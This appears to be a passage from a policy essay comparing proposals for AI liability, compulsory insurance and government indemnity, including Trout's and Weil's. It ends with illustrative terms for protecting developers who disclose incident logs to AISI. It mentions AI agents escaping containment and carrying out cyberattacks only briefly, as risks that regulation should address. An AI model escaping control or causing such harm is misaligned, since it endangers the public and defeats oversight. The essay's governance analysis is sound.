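Most academic proposals for government protection concern AI catastrophes rather than disclosure, and many use the Price-Anderson Act as their model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that a government could promise in advance to cover losses too large for private insurers, and ask for security measures, transparency or premiums in return. Information would then be part of what firms give in return for protection, as it was when the Treasury insured RBS's loans. The paper says the American government pays for the third layer of nuclear losses, but the Act makes no such promise for large reactors.

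*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a detailed version for AI. Developers of frontier models would be liable for events that caused, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe. Victims would not have to prove negligence, and only the developer would be liable. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to buy insurance.

Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, in response to the concern that a liability cap would encourage carelessness. If a developer worth $50 billion caused $300 billion of damage, its victims could recover at most $50 billion from it, even if it were legally liable for the full amount. A higher cap backed by compulsory insurance would make more money available. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making it safer.

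Developers would have difficulty finding anyone to sell them the insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports from conversations with insurers that a few might cover a developer for several hundred million dollars. They would charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, so $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. Trout, who by then worked for an AI insurance company, would require about $2 billion of cover or more, though $2 billion is only 1 per cent of $200 billion. He suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and that the government threaten to make insurers provide the cover if they do not.

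Trout hopes such an insurer would act as a second regulator. His best example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspections are normally confidential. When one American power company ignored its warnings, the institute reported the problem to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. An AI mutual with the same access might learn things a developer would not volunteer to AISI.

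Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more doubtful, arguing from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to judge how risky a particular AI developer is. Trout accepts that this is difficult but points out that a government agency would have the same problem. Insurers could still require certain precautions and charge more for larger operations. This would discourage developers from expanding recklessly, but a careful developer might pay as much as a careless one of the same size. Trout also acknowledges that insurers have sometimes encouraged customers to hide information to avoid liability.

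In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government indemnity for disasters that no insurer could cover, with a risk-based fee for each training run. He criticises the fees for the nuclear indemnity because they depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so an operator could not reduce them by running the reactor more safely.

To set the AI fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. Suppose 30 per cent of the experts say a disaster has more than a 1 per cent chance of happening, but on average they predicted that only 15 per cent would say so. Those who gave this answer would earn a bonus. In theory, the method rewards honesty if people expect most of the others to be honest too. Developers would want to understate the risk to lower their fees, so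 Trout would ignore a company's own answers when calculating its fee.

This is an ingenious way to get information from developers without seeing their secrets, and a company might disclose its view of a risk more readily than its logs. But the method reveals only what experts believe, and they may all be wrong about something that has never happened. AISI also would not learn from it how an agent had escaped. Trout recognises that the indemnity would be worthless after a disaster that destroyed the government, so for the worst risks his fee is in effect a tax on dangerous activity.

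The law professor Gabriel Weil would rely on lawsuits instead. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he explains that some harms are so large that nobody could collect the damages, because the company could not pay or the courts no longer existed. He proposes awarding punitive damages for smaller harms that suggest a larger danger, so that companies pay for the risk while they still can. Trout objects that this may be unconstitutional, that courts would have to guess the size of the risk, and that developers might find it less risky to spend money on lawyers than on safety.

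Punitive damages would give a developer a much stronger reason to prevent incidents, but also to hide any that occur. Suppose an agent causes $10 million of damage, and a court adds $200 million because the incident could easily have been far worse. If there is a 20 per cent chance that anyone will discover the developer's role, staying silent has an expected cost of $42 million, while reporting costs $210 million. Without the punitive damages, the figures would be $2 million and $10 million. Weil's approach therefore needs a legal duty to report, with heavy penalties for concealment.

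Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) that liability alone does not solve public good problems, in which people benefit from something without paying for it. Incident reports have this problem, because a developer's competitors can use them to fix the same fault. Weil and Arnold argue in *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) that insurance will probably not work without liability. A developer that could not be sued would have little to insure, and an insurer would have no reason to inspect it. This is a good reason to be wary of the proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) to protect certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

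The comparison with nuclear power has some merit. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls it the most direct parallel, since in both industries one mistake could do enormous damage before anyone could stop it. The paper concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. The comparison also fails in ways that matter for the law:

- **What counts as an accident.** A reactor operator can measure a release of radiation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what an "AI incident" is and how much cover each kind should have.
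- **Who caused it.** Radiation usually comes from a known site. After a cyberattack by an AI agent, the victim may have to prove which company's model was responsible. Developers would therefore still have reason to fear releasing their logs, even under a law that did not require proof of negligence.
- **How many companies can share the cost.** The owners of 95 American reactors would together contribute up to $15.8 billion after an accident. If five AI developers had to provide the same sum, each would owe about $3.2 billion.
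- **Who inspects the companies.** Reactor owners report faults mainly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can take away their licences. AISI cannot take away anything.

The last difference matters most for disclosure. A country that copied the nuclear cap without the nuclear regulator would give developers financial protection but have no reliable way to learn what they were doing. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) instead proposes a model law that would make developers liable for catastrophes even if they had taken reasonable care. This would strengthen victims' legal claims, but victims could not collect money that a developer did not have.

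The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, proposes a more sensible order of work in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. It recommends building an incident database modelled on NASA's aviation scheme while Congress prepares a nuclear-style backstop in stages. Neither insurers nor a government can price the risk without data on past losses.

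### Terms for a narrow scheme

A government that wanted to protect disclosure without insuring AI developers against the harm they cause could offer something like the following. The figures are illustrative.

| Term | Provision | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Losses covered | Private claims that arise only because the developer gave AISI the requested records | Leaves the developer liable for the incident itself |
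| Request | AISI lists in writing the records it needs | Prevents a document dump |
| Precautions | The developer removes unnecessary customer data and seeks consent if there is time | Makes a claim less likely |
| Deadline | A first account within 72 hours and the records within 15 days | Gives AISI time to prevent further harm |
| Forfeiture condition | Cover ends if the developer knowingly hides or alters records, but it can correct honest mistakes | Discourages selective disclosure |
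| Excess and cap | The developer pays the first £1 million, and the state pays up to £10 million above that | Limits the cost and gives the developer a reason to be careful |
| Exclusions | Fines, and disclosures that another country's law forbids | Avoids cancelling penalties or paying companies to break foreign law |
| Security | AISI shares unrepaired flaws only with people who can fix them | Reduces the danger of a leak |
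| Payment | Officials outside AISI decide claims and pay them from a separate budget | Leaves AISI free to issue warnings |
| End dates | New cover stops after two years, or when a power to compel begins; claims remain covered for six years after each disclosure | Keeps the scheme temporary without abandoning companies that relied on it |

If the bank won its £10 million, the developer would pay £1 million and the state £9 million. If the bank had a one-in-twenty chance of winning, the state's expected cost would be £450,000. That could be good value if the logs helped other developers to contain their agents.

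Regulatory penalties need a different arrangement from an indemnity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbour much like the EPA's Audit Policy, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. Britain could combine such a safe harbour with the indemnity if the data protection regulator agreed to the terms.

A regular scheme would need a statute, and the same bill could give AISI or a regulator the power to demand the logs. If Parliament passed both, the indemnity would be useful mainly for claims in foreign courts that did not accept a British order to hand them over as a defence.
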